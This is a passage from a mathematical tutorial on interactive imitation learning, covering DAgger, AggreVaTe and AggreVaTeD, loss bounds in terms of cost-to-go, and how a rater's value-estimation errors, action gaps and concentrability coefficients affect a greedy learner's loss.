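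DAgger had the same purpose, but adding noise achieves it without repeatedly questioning the teacher. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as the iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than noise, because its early policies performed so badly that they led the robot into states of little use for learning. This is a strong argument for using noise when the teacher is a person with limited time. The method assumes that the teacher can stabilise the system after a small push, which resembles the requirement that $\mu$ be small.

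### Language models that learn from their own text

Distillation of language models combines several of these conditions. In its plain form, a small model is trained on text generated by a large model, which is behaviour cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the small model generates the text, and the large model provides its probabilities for every possible next token at each position. The small model is then trained to match those probabilities. This is DAgger's second step, except that each label is a full probability distribution instead of a single action.

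Tokens come from a finite list, so the exponential lower bound for continuous actions does not apply. The small model also uses the same weights at every position, so if it could represent everything the large model does, the theory for well-specified learners implies that interaction would have no general advantage in the number of runs. But it usually can't, or there would be little reason to have the large model. This is the misspecified case, where behaviour cloning's loss grew fastest with the horizon in the robot experiments. Labelling also takes little compute, because a large model can score all the tokens of a finished text in a single pass without generating any text. The price ratio $C$ that Li and Zhang use may therefore be close to 1 or even below it.

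Recoverability varies more from text to text. A clumsy phrase in an essay lowers the reward only slightly if the large model continues from there. If the continuation doesn't correct a false step early in a proof, the proof may lose the whole mark, in which case $\mu$ is close to the full reward. Matching the large model token by token treats both slips alike if they are equally improbable, since the labels don't include how much reward each slip loses.

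## What does imitating a teacher's cost-to-go guarantee?

A learner that can't copy the teacher perfectly will make some mistakes, and it should make the cheap ones.

Suppose a drive has 100 steps, 10 beside a cliff and 90 on open road. A wrong action loses an average of 10 units of reward beside the cliff and 0.1 on the open road, even if the teacher takes over right after it. Suppose also that the learner can represent only two policies. Policy A errs in 1% of the cliff states and nowhere else, and policy B errs in 5% of the open-road states and nowhere else. If these errors don't change how often the car is in each place, A makes 0.1 errors per run and B makes 4.5. DAgger, which trains the learner to agree with the teacher, would select A, even though A loses 1 unit of reward per run and B loses only 0.45.

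Ross and Bagnell designed AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) to weigh each mistake by its cost.

### One measurement per run

AggreVaTe differs from DAgger mainly in what the teacher does once the learner has reached a state.

1. The current policy performs the task up to a step $h$ that the program picks at random.
2. In the state $s$ it has reached, the program tries some action $a$, which may be one the policy would not choose.
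3. The teacher takes over at step $h+1$ and finishes the run. The program records the total reward from step $h$ to the end as one measurement of $Q'_h(s,a)$, the teacher's value for that action.
4. After $m$ such runs, the program pools the data and retrains as in DAgger, and after $N$ rounds it keeps the best policy.

In the first round the teacher can also perform the steps before $h$, since there is no trained policy yet.

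If the data contained the value of every action in each recorded state, the program could pick the policy whose choices have the highest total value. This is cost-sensitive classification, in which some mistakes count more than others. But a run usually yields the value of only one action. In that case, the program can train a model $f_h(s,a)$ to predict the recorded totals by minimizing squared error, and the policy takes the action with the highest predicted total.

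Trying actions uniformly at random is the simplest rule for step 2, but it uses many runs on actions that are obviously bad. Ross and Bagnell suggest borrowing better rules from research on contextual bandits, problems in which a program sees only the outcome of the option it picked. Most bandit algorithms are only partly suited to this task because they also try to limit poor outcomes during exploration, and here only the final policy matters.

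Because each measurement takes a whole run, Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger first to get a reasonable policy, then refining it with AggreVaTe. This is less of a problem in tasks such as parsing a sentence, where a program can often calculate the teacher's cost-to-go quickly from the correct answer.

### Why the loss grows linearly

Let $\xi$ be the learner's average shortfall per step, compared with the action that has the best teacher value, on the states the learner itself visits:

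$$\xi=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\Big[\max_a Q'_h(s,a)-Q'_h(s,\pi)\Big].$$

(Papers usually write $\epsilon$ for this quantity and call the result an $\epsilon H$ bound. Here $\varepsilon$ is a rater's error about values.) The performance difference lemma, over the learner's states, gives the gap between teacher and learner. Adding and subtracting the best teacher value in each state then gives

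$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi')-J(\pi)&=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\big[V'_h(s)-Q'_h(s,\pi)\big]\\
&=\xi H-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\Big[\max_a Q'_h(s,a)-V'_h(s)\Big]\;\le\;\xi H.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last step holds because $V'_h(s)$ is an average of $Q'_h(s,a)$ over the teacher's own choices, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

Behaviour cloning's bound had a second factor of $H$ for the rewards that each mistake could reduce. That factor doesn't appear here because $Q'_h(s,a)$ already includes everything that happens after the action, assuming the teacher acts from then on. The lemma also accounts for the difference between the teacher's states and the learner's, since $\xi$ is an average over the states the learner visits.

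The loss can still be quadratic in $H$ under this guarantee, because $\xi$ itself may grow in proportion to $H$ if one wrong action can lose the whole remaining reward. Suppose the teacher always takes the best action under its own values, and the learner disagrees with it at a rate $\tilde\eta$. Then $\xi$ is at most $\mu\tilde\eta$, where $\mu$ is the recoverability constant, and the bound is no worse than DAgger's $\mu H\tilde\eta$. Unlike DAgger, AggreVaTe minimises $\xi$ directly, so a learner that can't avoid every error is trained to make its errors where they lose little reward. In the twenty-step task this makes no difference, because every hasty choice loses the same 0.02. A learner that is hasty 1% of the time has $\xi=0.0002$ and loses exactly $\xi H=0.004$.

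### Class error, regret and finite samples

The derivation above covers a single policy with a known shortfall. AggreVaTe produces a sequence $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$, and each policy changes the states in the next batch of data. Let $\xi_i(\pi)$ be the shortfall of a policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. The average shortfall of the sequence, with each policy on its own states, splits into two parts:

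$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i(\pi_i)=\underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i(\pi)}_{\xi_{\text{class}}}+\xi_{\text{regret}}.$$

Since the best policy in the sequence is at least as good as the average one, the full theorem, with unlimited data in each round, is

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;H\big(\xi_{\text{class}}+\xi_{\text{regret}}\big)+O\!\left(\frac{Q_{\max}H\log H}{\alpha N}\right),$$

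where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible value.

The class error $\xi_{\text{class}}$ is the shortfall of the best single policy the learner could have chosen in hindsight, and more rounds don't remove it. It is large on the narrow road between cliffs, which only the teacher can drive.

The regret $\xi_{\text{regret}}$ measures how much worse the sequence did than that best single policy. With a no-regret algorithm, it goes to zero as the number of rounds increases, as it does for DAgger.

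The last term arises because, in early rounds, the program may let the teacher make some of the choices before step $h$. In round $i$ it does so with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^{i-1}$. Some of the data then come from states the learner wouldn't reach alone. Only about the first $(\log H)/\alpha$ rounds matter, and their effect disappears when $N$ is large.

With limited data, the program has to estimate the teacher's values too. Ross and Bagnell analyse the version that tries actions uniformly at random and fits $f$ by squared error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the first term of the bound becomes

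$$2\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}\;H\,\sqrt{\hat\xi_{\text{class}}+\hat\xi_{\text{regret}}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{Nm}}\right)},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and the hats mark errors in squared prediction units instead of reward. The 2 is there because the model may overrate the action it picks and underrate the best one. The factor $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}$ allows for the case where the prediction error is concentrated on a single action, which uniform exploration tries only once in $|\mathcal{A}|$ runs. The outer square root converts squared errors back to ordinary ones, and Ross and Bagnell note that other training losses avoid it.

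This bound is too loose to show how much data a real task needs. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in the twenty-step task, the terms under the outer root must add up to about 0.000003. Even with a perfect model class, making the sampling term that small would take on the order of $10^{11}$ runs. Comparing two actions directly in one state takes far fewer. After three hasty choices, the teacher's success rate is 94% if the next action is careful and 92% if it is hasty. With about 1,300 finished runs for each action, the expected difference is twice its standard error. A model that treats the difference as the same in every state could pool the runs from all states.

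### How the learner can beat the teacher

The inequality in the derivation discarded a term that works in the learner's favour. With that term kept, the result is exact:

$$J(\pi)=J(\pi')+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\Big[\max_a A'_h(s,a)\Big]-\xi H.$$

The sum is the total of what the teacher could gain in each state by taking the best action once and then going back to its usual behaviour. If these gains exceed the learner's shortfall, the learner beats the teacher. A learner with $\xi=0$ takes the action with the best teacher value in every state it reaches, so it does at least as well as the teacher. In reinforcement learning this is one step of *policy improvement*. Policy iteration, a standard method for finding an optimal policy, repeats that step with the improved policy as the new teacher.

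Suppose the teacher in the twenty-step task is hasty half the time. It makes 10 hasty choices per run on average and succeeds 80% of the time, as does a perfect copy of its behaviour. But the teacher's true values are still 0.02 higher for the careful action in every state, because each hasty choice lowers the chance of success by 0.02. The careful action therefore has an advantage of 0.01 over the teacher's average choice at each step. This adds up to 0.2 over 20 steps, so a learner that follows the values always succeeds.

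*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* defines the class error by comparing the learner's best policy with the teacher's average choice instead of with the best action. The class error is therefore negative whenever some available policy improves on the teacher in the states the sequence visits. The same analysis shows why DAgger offers no such gain over the teacher. DAgger is AggreVaTe on a substitute task where the only penalty is the distance from the teacher's action, so the teacher is perfect by definition and no learner can do better.

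One step of improvement may still leave the learner far from the best policy. An opening move that helps only if a certain second move follows has a high cost-to-go under a teacher that never plays the second move, so the learner will avoid it. Algorithms such as LOLS address this by also measuring how well the learner would finish the run.

### When later policies get worse

When the class error is small, the theorem guarantees that some policy in the sequence is good, but not necessarily the last one. Practitioners often return the last policy anyway because it was trained on the most data. *Convergence of Value Aggregation* gives a two-step task in which returning the last policy fails badly.

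The state starts at 0, and a policy is a single number $x$ that the learner uses as its action in both steps. The first action incurs no loss and moves the state to $10x$. The loss for the second action is its squared distance from the state. The learner can represent the best policy, $x=0$, which has zero loss. The teacher always sets its action equal to the current state.

The first policy is $x=1$, which leads to a second state of 10. The best action there is 10, so the next policy is $x=10$, which leads to state 100. The best single action for states 10 and 100 is their average, 55, which leads to state 550. The average of 10, 100 and 550 is 220, so the fourth policy is $x=220$. Each policy's loss is $81x^2$, so the losses rise from 81 to 8,100, about 245,000 and about 3.9 million.

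The teacher's values are correct throughout, but they make every first action look harmless, because the teacher would match the new state and lose nothing. A learner that has to use the same number twice can lose because of its first action. The class error is also large here, even though the class contains an optimal policy, because no single number suits all the states that the earlier policies reached.

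If the first action moves the state to $cx$ with $c$ below 1, the sequence converges to the best policy. More generally, convergence depends on how strongly a change of policy changes the states it visits. Adding regularization to the training can restore convergence in unstable cases. Otherwise, the program has to keep all its policies and find the best one with further runs, which requires more data and adds some error.

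Ross and Bagnell offer a variant for learners that can't match the teacher. The program draws a starting state from the teacher's runs, and the learner finishes the run rather than the teacher. The recorded total then reflects what the learner can do, which would keep it off the narrow road. But the guarantee contains a new term, $HQ_{\max}$ times the average distance between the starting states and the states a good policy would visit. When values can be as large as $H$, this term is quadratic in the horizon, so the guarantee is weak unless the two sets of states are very similar.

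### AggreVaTeD and the exponential saving

AggreVaTe's original form retrains on all the data in every round, which becomes slow for a large neural network. Sun and colleagues replaced the retraining with small gradient steps and called the result AggreVaTeD, with the last D for "differentiable". Let $w$ be the network's weights and $\pi_n$ its current policy. The program runs $\pi_n$ and changes $w$ in the direction

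$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi_n}}\Big[\sum_a \nabla_w\,\pi_w(a\mid s)\;Q'_h(s,a)\Big].$$

The step makes actions with high teacher values more likely in the states the learner has just visited. Replacing $Q'_h(s,a)$ with the advantage $A'_h(s,a)$ leaves its average direction unchanged and reduces its noise. The program can also discard its data after each step. But AggreVaTe's guarantee, like DAgger's, doesn't cover deep networks.

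Ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses the same formula, with the learner's own values in place of the teacher's. The learner has to estimate its values from its own runs, which contain little information while it still performs poorly. In the arm-swinging task, the teacher's values were informative from the first run, but an untrained network almost never earned any reward within 200 steps. The reinforcement learning methods failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 trials.

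Sun and colleagues proved that this advantage can be exponential. They measured cumulative regret, the total by which the learner's policies fall short of the teacher over $N$ runs. In their task, the learner starts each run at the root of a binary tree with $S$ states and turns left or right until it reaches a leaf, which alone determines the cost. Any reinforcement learning algorithm has an expected regret of at least order $\sqrt{SN}$, because it has to try the leaves to find the best one. With the exact values of an optimal teacher, AggreVaTe's regret is at most of order $\ln S$. At each fork, the values show which branch leads to the best remaining leaf, so the learner never needs to explore the other branch. In a tree with 20 levels and about a million states, $\sqrt S$ is about 1,000 and $\ln S$ is about 14.

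If the learner sees only noisy, unbiased estimates of the values, it can't safely discard half a tree after one comparison. Its regret then grows with $\sqrt N$ again, but the number of states still affects the regret only through a logarithm.

The theorem is correct, but the comparison overstates imitation's advantage because the teacher is optimal and its values already contain the result of the search that the reinforcement learner has to do from scratch. Regret measures the learner's shortfall but not the work of producing those values. For general tasks with finitely many states, Sun and colleagues found a smaller advantage. Their regret bound for imitation is better than that of a near-optimal reinforcement learning algorithm by a factor of about $\sqrt{H|\mathcal{A}|S}$, provided the teacher's expected cost doesn't grow with $H$.

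They also tested AggreVaTeD on parsing handwritten algebra. A network had to turn images of the symbols into a tree showing which symbol depends on which, making one decision at a time. The data was 400 sets of equations, and the program built the teacher from the correct trees. The table gives the scores, where 1 is a perfect parse and an untrained network gets about 0.15.

| Training method | Recurrent network | Feed-forward network |
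|---|---|---|
| AggreVaTeD | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Copying the teacher's actions | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The reported spread is about 0.1 for most of these scores, so the recurrent network's gain over copying is at most suggestive. The feed-forward network's gain is far too large for that spread to explain. That network received only the three most recent items from each part of the parser's memory. It couldn't reconstruct the full state from them, so it couldn't imitate the teacher exactly. As in the driving example, information about each mistake's cost-to-go helped most when the learner couldn't avoid mistakes.

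### Measured and judged cost-to-go

All these guarantees need the recorded totals to be right on average. The requirement enters the finite-sample proof through a fact about squared errors. If $X$ is a recorded total and $Q'$ is its true average, then for any prediction $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-f)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Q')^2\big]=(f-Q')^2.$$

The left side is how much worse $f$ predicts the noisy totals than the true value does. The right side is how far $f$ is from the true value. So as $f$ gets better at predicting the totals, it gets closer to the true value, however noisy each total is.

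Letting the teacher finish the run satisfies this requirement almost automatically. In the twenty-step task, every run ends in 0 or 1, so no single measurement is close to 0.94, but the average over many runs is. An earlier version of AggreVaTeD used only one teacher run per estimate on a simulated walker and beat the teacher by 5.4%. The published version, which subtracts an estimate of the average value to reduce noise, beat the teacher by 13.7%.

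The measurement is unbiased only for that particular teacher under the conditions of the run. If a human driver concentrates harder after an abrupt takeover than on an ordinary trip, the totals reflect that extra attention. Letting the teacher finish removes only forecasting errors. If a person scores the finished result wrongly, the total includes that mistake.

The proof requires unbiased values, meaning values that are right on average, but some experiments don't meet this requirement. For the pole and arm tasks, Sun and colleagues took the values from a deep Q-network, a neural network trained to predict future reward, and nothing ensures that its predictions are unbiased. Those learners beat their teachers anyway. A learner can succeed with biased values as long as the best action still ranks first in most states.

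A learner can also aim at a teacher's cost-to-go without observing it. Viano and colleagues let the learner query only the teacher's actions and give it a set of candidate value functions that must include the true one. Their algorithm, OVI, looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the teacher under *every* candidate. It trains the policy one step at a time, starting from the first, so that the states at each step are fixed before it chooses actions there. This avoids both long measurements and biased forecasts. However, the number of queries required grows as $H^5$ and as the inverse fourth power of the permitted loss, so the guarantee is quantitatively weak. It also covers only matching the teacher, because without rewards or values the learner can't identify which departures from the teacher's behaviour would be improvements.

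A rater's forecast takes much less work to obtain than any of these. Ross and Bagnell allow for it in a footnote, where they write that the cost-to-go may come from a finished run or directly from the expert. Their proof covers the second option only if the expert's estimates are correct on average. If they average to $Q'+\varepsilon$ instead, the identity above holds with $Q'+\varepsilon$ in place of $Q'$, and the model converges to the wrong values. Suppose a rater in the twenty-step task puts the chance of success after a hasty action at 95% when it is 92%, and correctly gives 94% for the careful one. A learner trained on ten thousand such ratings will learn to choose the hasty action. Its training error will not reveal the mistake, because the model predicts the ratings very well.

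Finished runs can reveal this kind of error. If the teacher completes about 330 runs after that hasty action, the expected success rate is two standard errors below the rater's forecast.

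## How much harm do wrong value estimates do?

That rater's error of three percentage points misled the learner because the hasty and careful actions differed by only two. A much larger error would have done no harm if the careful action had still scored higher. The largest error limits the possible loss, but the actual loss depends on how the errors differ between actions and on which states the learner visits.

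### The limit for a greedy learner

Assume that the learner reproduces the reported values perfectly and follows the greedy policy $g$, which takes the action with the highest reported value in each state. All of its loss then comes from the rater. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any score, so that $|\hat Q_h(s,a)-Q'_h(s,a)|\le\varepsilon$ everywhere, and let $a^{\star}$ be the action with the highest true value in state $s$. Then

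$$Q'_h(s,a^{\star})\;\le\;\hat Q_h(s,a^{\star})+\varepsilon\;\le\;\hat Q_h(s,g_h(s))+\varepsilon\;\le\;Q'_h(s,g_h(s))+2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $g$ picks the highest reported value, and the outer two use the limit on the error. In the worst case the rater underrates the best action by $\varepsilon$ and overrates the chosen one by $\varepsilon$, so one choice loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The performance difference lemma adds up these losses over the learner's own states:

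$$J(\pi')-J(g)\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{g}}\big[Q'_h(s,a^{\star})-Q'_h(s,g_h(s))\big]\le 2\varepsilon H.$$

This is AggreVaTe's $\xi H$ bound with $2\varepsilon$ in place of $\xi$. If the teacher is optimal, the bound also limits how much worse the learner can do than the best possible policy.

The loss in the twenty-step task can come close to the bound. Suppose the rater underrates every careful action by 0.011 and overrates every hasty one by 0.011. At the first step, the careful action has a true value of 1 and a score of 0.989, while the hasty action has a true value of 0.98 and a score of 0.991. The hasty action also scores 0.002 higher at every later step, so the learner chooses it all 20 times and succeeds in only 60% of its runs. The loss is 0.40, and the bound is $2\times0.011\times20=0.44$. As the errors shrink towards 0.01, the loss stays at 0.40 and the bound falls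 towards it, so the constant 2 in the general bound cannot be made smaller.

### Singh and Yee's discounted version

The result is older than interactive imitation. By the early 1990s, researchers had begun to replace tables of values, which had one entry per state, with approximations that could cover many more states. They did not know whether a small error in such an approximation could ruin the policy. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that it could not in endless tasks that discount rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

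Their proof looks at the state where the greedy policy loses most. Call that loss $L$, and let the estimates of the optimal policy's action values be off by at most $\varepsilon$. The greedy choice loses at most $2\varepsilon$ if an optimal policy takes over afterwards. The greedy policy carries on instead, but from the next state it can lose at most another $L$, which counts for $\gamma L$ after the delay. So

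$$L\le 2\varepsilon+\gamma L,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad L\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 20, and an error of 0.011 again gives 0.44. If the program instead estimates state values, and knows the rewards and where each action leads, the bound improves slightly to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because the errors are discounted by one step. Mastin and Jaillet mention similar bounds for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

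Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss can mean complete failure. If the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and $\gamma=0.9$, then the value of the starting state is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much. The developer of such a task has to choose the rewards and the discount so that failure noticeably lowers the total.

### When the error grows with the task

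The bound is linear in $H$ only if $\varepsilon$ stays the same when the task gets longer. This is plausible for a pass-or-fail task, since no value exceeds 1. But when every step can give a reward of 1, values can be as large as $H$, so a rater who is accurate to within a fixed fraction $\delta$ can make errors as large as $\varepsilon=\delta H$. The bound then becomes $2\delta H^2$, which is quadratic again.

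The quadratic growth can occur. For example, suppose a machine makes one unit of product per step, and its operator can rush. Each rushed step wears the machine and lowers its output by 0.002 units in that step and every later one, so rushing at step $h$ loses $0.002(H-h+1)$ units. A rater whose errors slightly exceed 0.1% of the number of remaining steps can get every comparison wrong. The learner then loses 0.11 units in a ten-step task and 10.1 units in a hundred-step task, about 92 times as much.

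Raters who forecast the whole future are likely to make errors of this kind, because a longer future contains more to misjudge. But they may also misjudge all the available actions in much the same way, in which case the bound is far too pessimistic.

### Errors that all actions share

The greedy choice depends only on how the scores in one state compare with each other. From the reported values, $Q'_h(s,a^{\star})-Q'_h(s,g_h(s))$ is at most

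$$\varepsilon_h(s,g_h(s))-\varepsilon_h(s,a^{\star}),$$

the chosen action's error minus the best action's error. Anything the two errors have in common cancels. If the errors within any one state differ by at most $\omega$, the loss is at most $\omega H$, however large the errors themselves are. A rater who believes the whole task is hopeless, and scores every action 0.2 too low, does no harm to a greedy learner.

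Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove a version for learners that change their policy a little at a time. Their learners are language models that use tools over many turns, where a turn is a complete output such as a search query. Let $\alpha$ be the largest change in any state between the old and new policies, measured as the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. Let $\hat S$ be the improvement that the estimated advantages predict on the old policy's states, and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest true advantage in absolute value. For $H$ turns,

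$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\;\ge\;\hat S-2A_{\max}H(H-1)\alpha^2-2\alpha H\varepsilon_A.$$

The middle term accounts for the change in the states the policy visits. The last term is the loss caused by wrong estimates, and $\varepsilon_A$ measures only the part of the error that differs between actions. The part shared by all actions cancels because the action probabilities sum to 1 under both policies.

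With $\alpha=1$, the last term is $2\varepsilon_A H$, the same as for the greedy learner. With $\alpha=0.01$, the rater who is off by 0.011 can cause an estimation loss of at most 0.0044 in one update of the twenty-step task. But if the same rater scores the actions after every update, a hundred small updates in the same direction can lead to the same policy as one greedy step.

A simple way to estimate an advantage is to take the final reward of a run and subtract the prediction of a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward from the current state. Even a badly wrong prediction shifts the estimates for all actions in that state equally, so the error cancels when those actions are compared. Many methods also use the critic's predictions for later states to reduce noise. Errors in those predictions depend on where the action leads, so they don't cancel.

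Ren, Yang and colleagues construct a case where such an error reverses the effect of training. A model writes a turn of four tokens, and only the first one matters. One choice leads to a reward of 0.55 and the other to 0.45, and the model picks each half the time. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 before the turn, but after the first token it predicts 0.35 for the better choice and 0.65 for the worse. Training that uses these predictions to assign credit to each token then favours the worse choice. If the probability of the better token drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the estimated performance rises by about 0.0095 while the true expected reward falls by 0.01. The critic's errors average to zero over the two choices, so a test of its average error would not detect them.

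### Errors smaller than the action gap

An error that differs between actions is still harmless if it is too small to change their order. Let $\Delta_h(s)$ be the action gap in state $s$. If every score there is off by less than $\Delta_h(s)/2$, the best action keeps the highest score and the learner loses nothing in that state. The table shows the effect of this threshold in the twenty-step task, where half the gap is 0.01.

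| Error in the rater's scores | Largest error $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon H$ | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions 0.2 too low | 0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Careful 0.009 too low, hasty 0.009 too high | 0.009 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Careful 0.011 too low, hasty 0.011 too high | 0.011 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| The same, but only in the last five steps | 0.011 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Careful 0.5 too low, but only after an earlier hasty choice | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |

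The second and third raters differ by 0.002 in accuracy, but the learner's success rate falls from 100% with the second to 60% with the third. The drop is so large because every step has the same gap. The last rater does no harm because the learner is careful at the first step and never reaches the states with bad scores. But if the learner also slipped 1% of the time, its first slip would take it into those states and it would stay hasty until the end. The average loss would be about 0.04.

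In most tasks the gap varies from state to state. A greedy learner can lose reward only in states where the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$, and there it loses at most $2\varepsilon$. Suppose that among the states it visits, the share with a gap of $x$ or less is at most $cx$ for some constant $c$. Then at most a fraction $2c\varepsilon$ of its steps can go wrong, and the total loss is at most

$$H\cdot 2c\varepsilon\cdot 2\varepsilon=4c\varepsilon^2H.$$

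The limit on the loss now shrinks with the square of the error, so halving the rater's error cuts the limit to a quarter. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, $c$ is 5, and an error of 0.01 over 20 steps gives a limit of 0.04, where $2\varepsilon H$ would give 0.40. The limit is lower because the rater mostly gets close decisions wrong, and those mistakes lose little. This advantage disappears in tasks like the twenty-step one, where every decision is close and the small losses add up.

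A related condition holds for learners that change gradually. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a group of attempts at the same task into one model of which actions led where. It shows that changing the policy in the direction of the estimated advantages doesn't lower the success value in this model, as long as the largest error in each affected state is no more than the standard deviation of the true advantages there. With two equally likely actions, that standard deviation is half the action gap. The guarantee covers the model built from recorded attempts, which may differ from the real environment.

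### A wrong reward applied consistently

A rater may also misjudge values because they are wrong about what individual steps are worth. Suppose the rater believes in a reward $\hat r$ that differs from the true reward by at most $\eta$ at each step, and reports values that are exactly right for $\hat r$. Over $H$ steps, these errors can add up to an error of $\eta H$ in a value. Substituting $\varepsilon=\eta H$ into the general bound gives $2\eta H^2$.

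The true limit is much lower. Let $\hat J$ be the expected total of $\hat r$ over a run. For any policy, $J$ and $\hat J$ differ by at most $\eta H$. Split the learner's loss into three parts:

$$J(\pi')-J(g)=\big[J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi')\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi')-\hat J(g)\big]+\big[\hat J(g)-J(g)\big]\le 2\eta H.$$

The first and last brackets are each at most $\eta H$. The middle bracket is never positive, because $g$ follows correct values for $\hat r$ and so does at least as well as the teacher under $\hat r$. If the rater's values assume the best possible continuation under $\hat r$, then $g$ is optimal for $\hat r$ and the same limit applies to the loss against any policy.

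For 100 steps and $\eta=0.01$, the general bound is 200, although the learner can lose at most 100 in total. The consistent bound is 2. Suppose a rater falsely believes that a certain valley contains treasure. The learner goes there, finds nothing, and loses only the time spent on one detour, even though the false belief raised the score of every action on the way. A rater who believes at every step that the treasure is round the next corner can cause a detour at every step.

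When a rater's errors are consistent, the loss stays linear, but it can still be serious. For example, a rater might wrongly credit every hasty action with 0.03 for the time it saves. The learner then chooses the hasty action every time and loses 0.40.

Any set of scores is consistent with some reward. That implied reward is the score of an action minus the expected highest score at the next step, and under it the scores would be exactly right for a policy that always picks the highest-scoring action. The important quantity is the gap between the implied reward and the true one. The rater who is off by 0.011 scores the first hasty action 0.991, and the highest score at the next step is 0.971. The scores therefore imply a reward of 0.02 for the hasty action, but the true reward is 0. Each further hasty choice lowers the score by another 0.02, so someone who compares scores from one step to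 the next can see the problem before any run ends.

Singh and Yee recommend a similar check because computing $\varepsilon$ requires the true values. In the discounted setting, if the mismatch between successive values is at most $\eta$, the values themselves are off by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Their bound for state values then becomes $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is quadratic in the effective horizon. For action values, the consistency argument gives a bound of $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$ directly. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\eta=0.001$, the state-value bound is 0.76 and the action-value bound is 0.04.

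### A small average error can be misleading

These limits all use the largest error, but tests of a rater or trained model normally measure the average error on a dataset. The average can be much smaller than the largest error.

Suppose the data come from a teacher in the twenty-step task who is hasty 1% of the time. The scores for careful actions are exact, and those for hasty actions are 0.03 too high. A test on the recorded actions gives an average error of 0.0003, because only 1% of them are hasty. But the hasty action has the higher score everywhere, so the learner always takes it. The average error on the learner's actions is therefore 0.03, a hundred times the test result, and the loss is 0.40. If no error were larger than 0.0003, the loss could be at most 0.012.

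To turn an average error into a guarantee, one has to know how much more often the learner may visit a state and take an action than the data do. Munos introduced a measure of this in 2003, now known as a concentrability coefficient. Course notes by Jamieson (2026) give a version for tasks with $H$ steps. Let $\nu_h(s,a)$ be the share of the data for step $h$ that consists of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at that step and takes $a$. The coefficient $C$ is the smallest number for which

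$$d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\le C\,\nu_h(s,a)$$

for every policy, step, state and action. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average absolute error on the data, then the average error on anything the learner might do is at most $C\bar\varepsilon$. One step's loss is at most the error on the chosen action plus the error on the best one, so the total is at most $2C\bar\varepsilon H$.

If the data include every state and action about equally often, $C$ is moderate. With the mostly careful teacher, a run of 20 hasty choices has probability $0.01^{20}$, so $C$ is $10^{40}$. If the teacher never makes a hasty choice, no finite $C$ exists. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) describes the same difficulty in terms of how much data is needed. When the recorded policy takes one action with at least some fixed probability in every state, evaluating a policy that always takes the other action can require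 a number of runs that grows exponentially with the horizon.

The largest ratio is a pessimistic measure. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced it with the square root of the average squared ratio, which gives less weight to high-ratio states that make up very little of the data. In their example, a policy always drifts to one end of a chain of 1,000 states, and the data is spread evenly over the chain. The largest ratio tends to 1,000, but their measure tends to about 32, the square root of 1,000. Their measure is still large for the hasty learner, because its path makes up almost none of the data.

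Policy iteration repeats the greedy step, and Farahmand and colleagues study the case where the values are estimated. In the classical bound, the final policy's loss relative to the best policy is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest error in the estimated values. The second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one policy's shortfall carries over into the next. At $\gamma=0.95$ the multiplier is 760, compared with 40 for one greedy step on estimates of the optimal values. Errors from early rounds fade exponentially, so Farahmand and colleagues suggest using more data in later rounds.

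Changing the policy slowly can reduce the dependence on unfamiliar states. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) compares several methods and finds that the guarantee for conservative policy iteration has the best constant. This algorithm, from Kakade and Langford, mixes only a small share of each new policy into the old one. Its guarantee requires data that cover roughly the states an optimal policy visits, which a good teacher's demonstrations can supply. But the algorithm also needs the current learner's values on those states, so it has to measure them again after every change and can't use a rater's old scores for the teacher instead.

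Another remedy is to make the value estimates most accurate in the states the resulting policy will visit. Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* derives better loss bounds for estimates whose errors are weighted by that policy's own state distribution. This distribution isn't known in advance because it depends on the estimates. AggreVaTe approaches it over successive rounds.

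### Choosing the highest of many estimates

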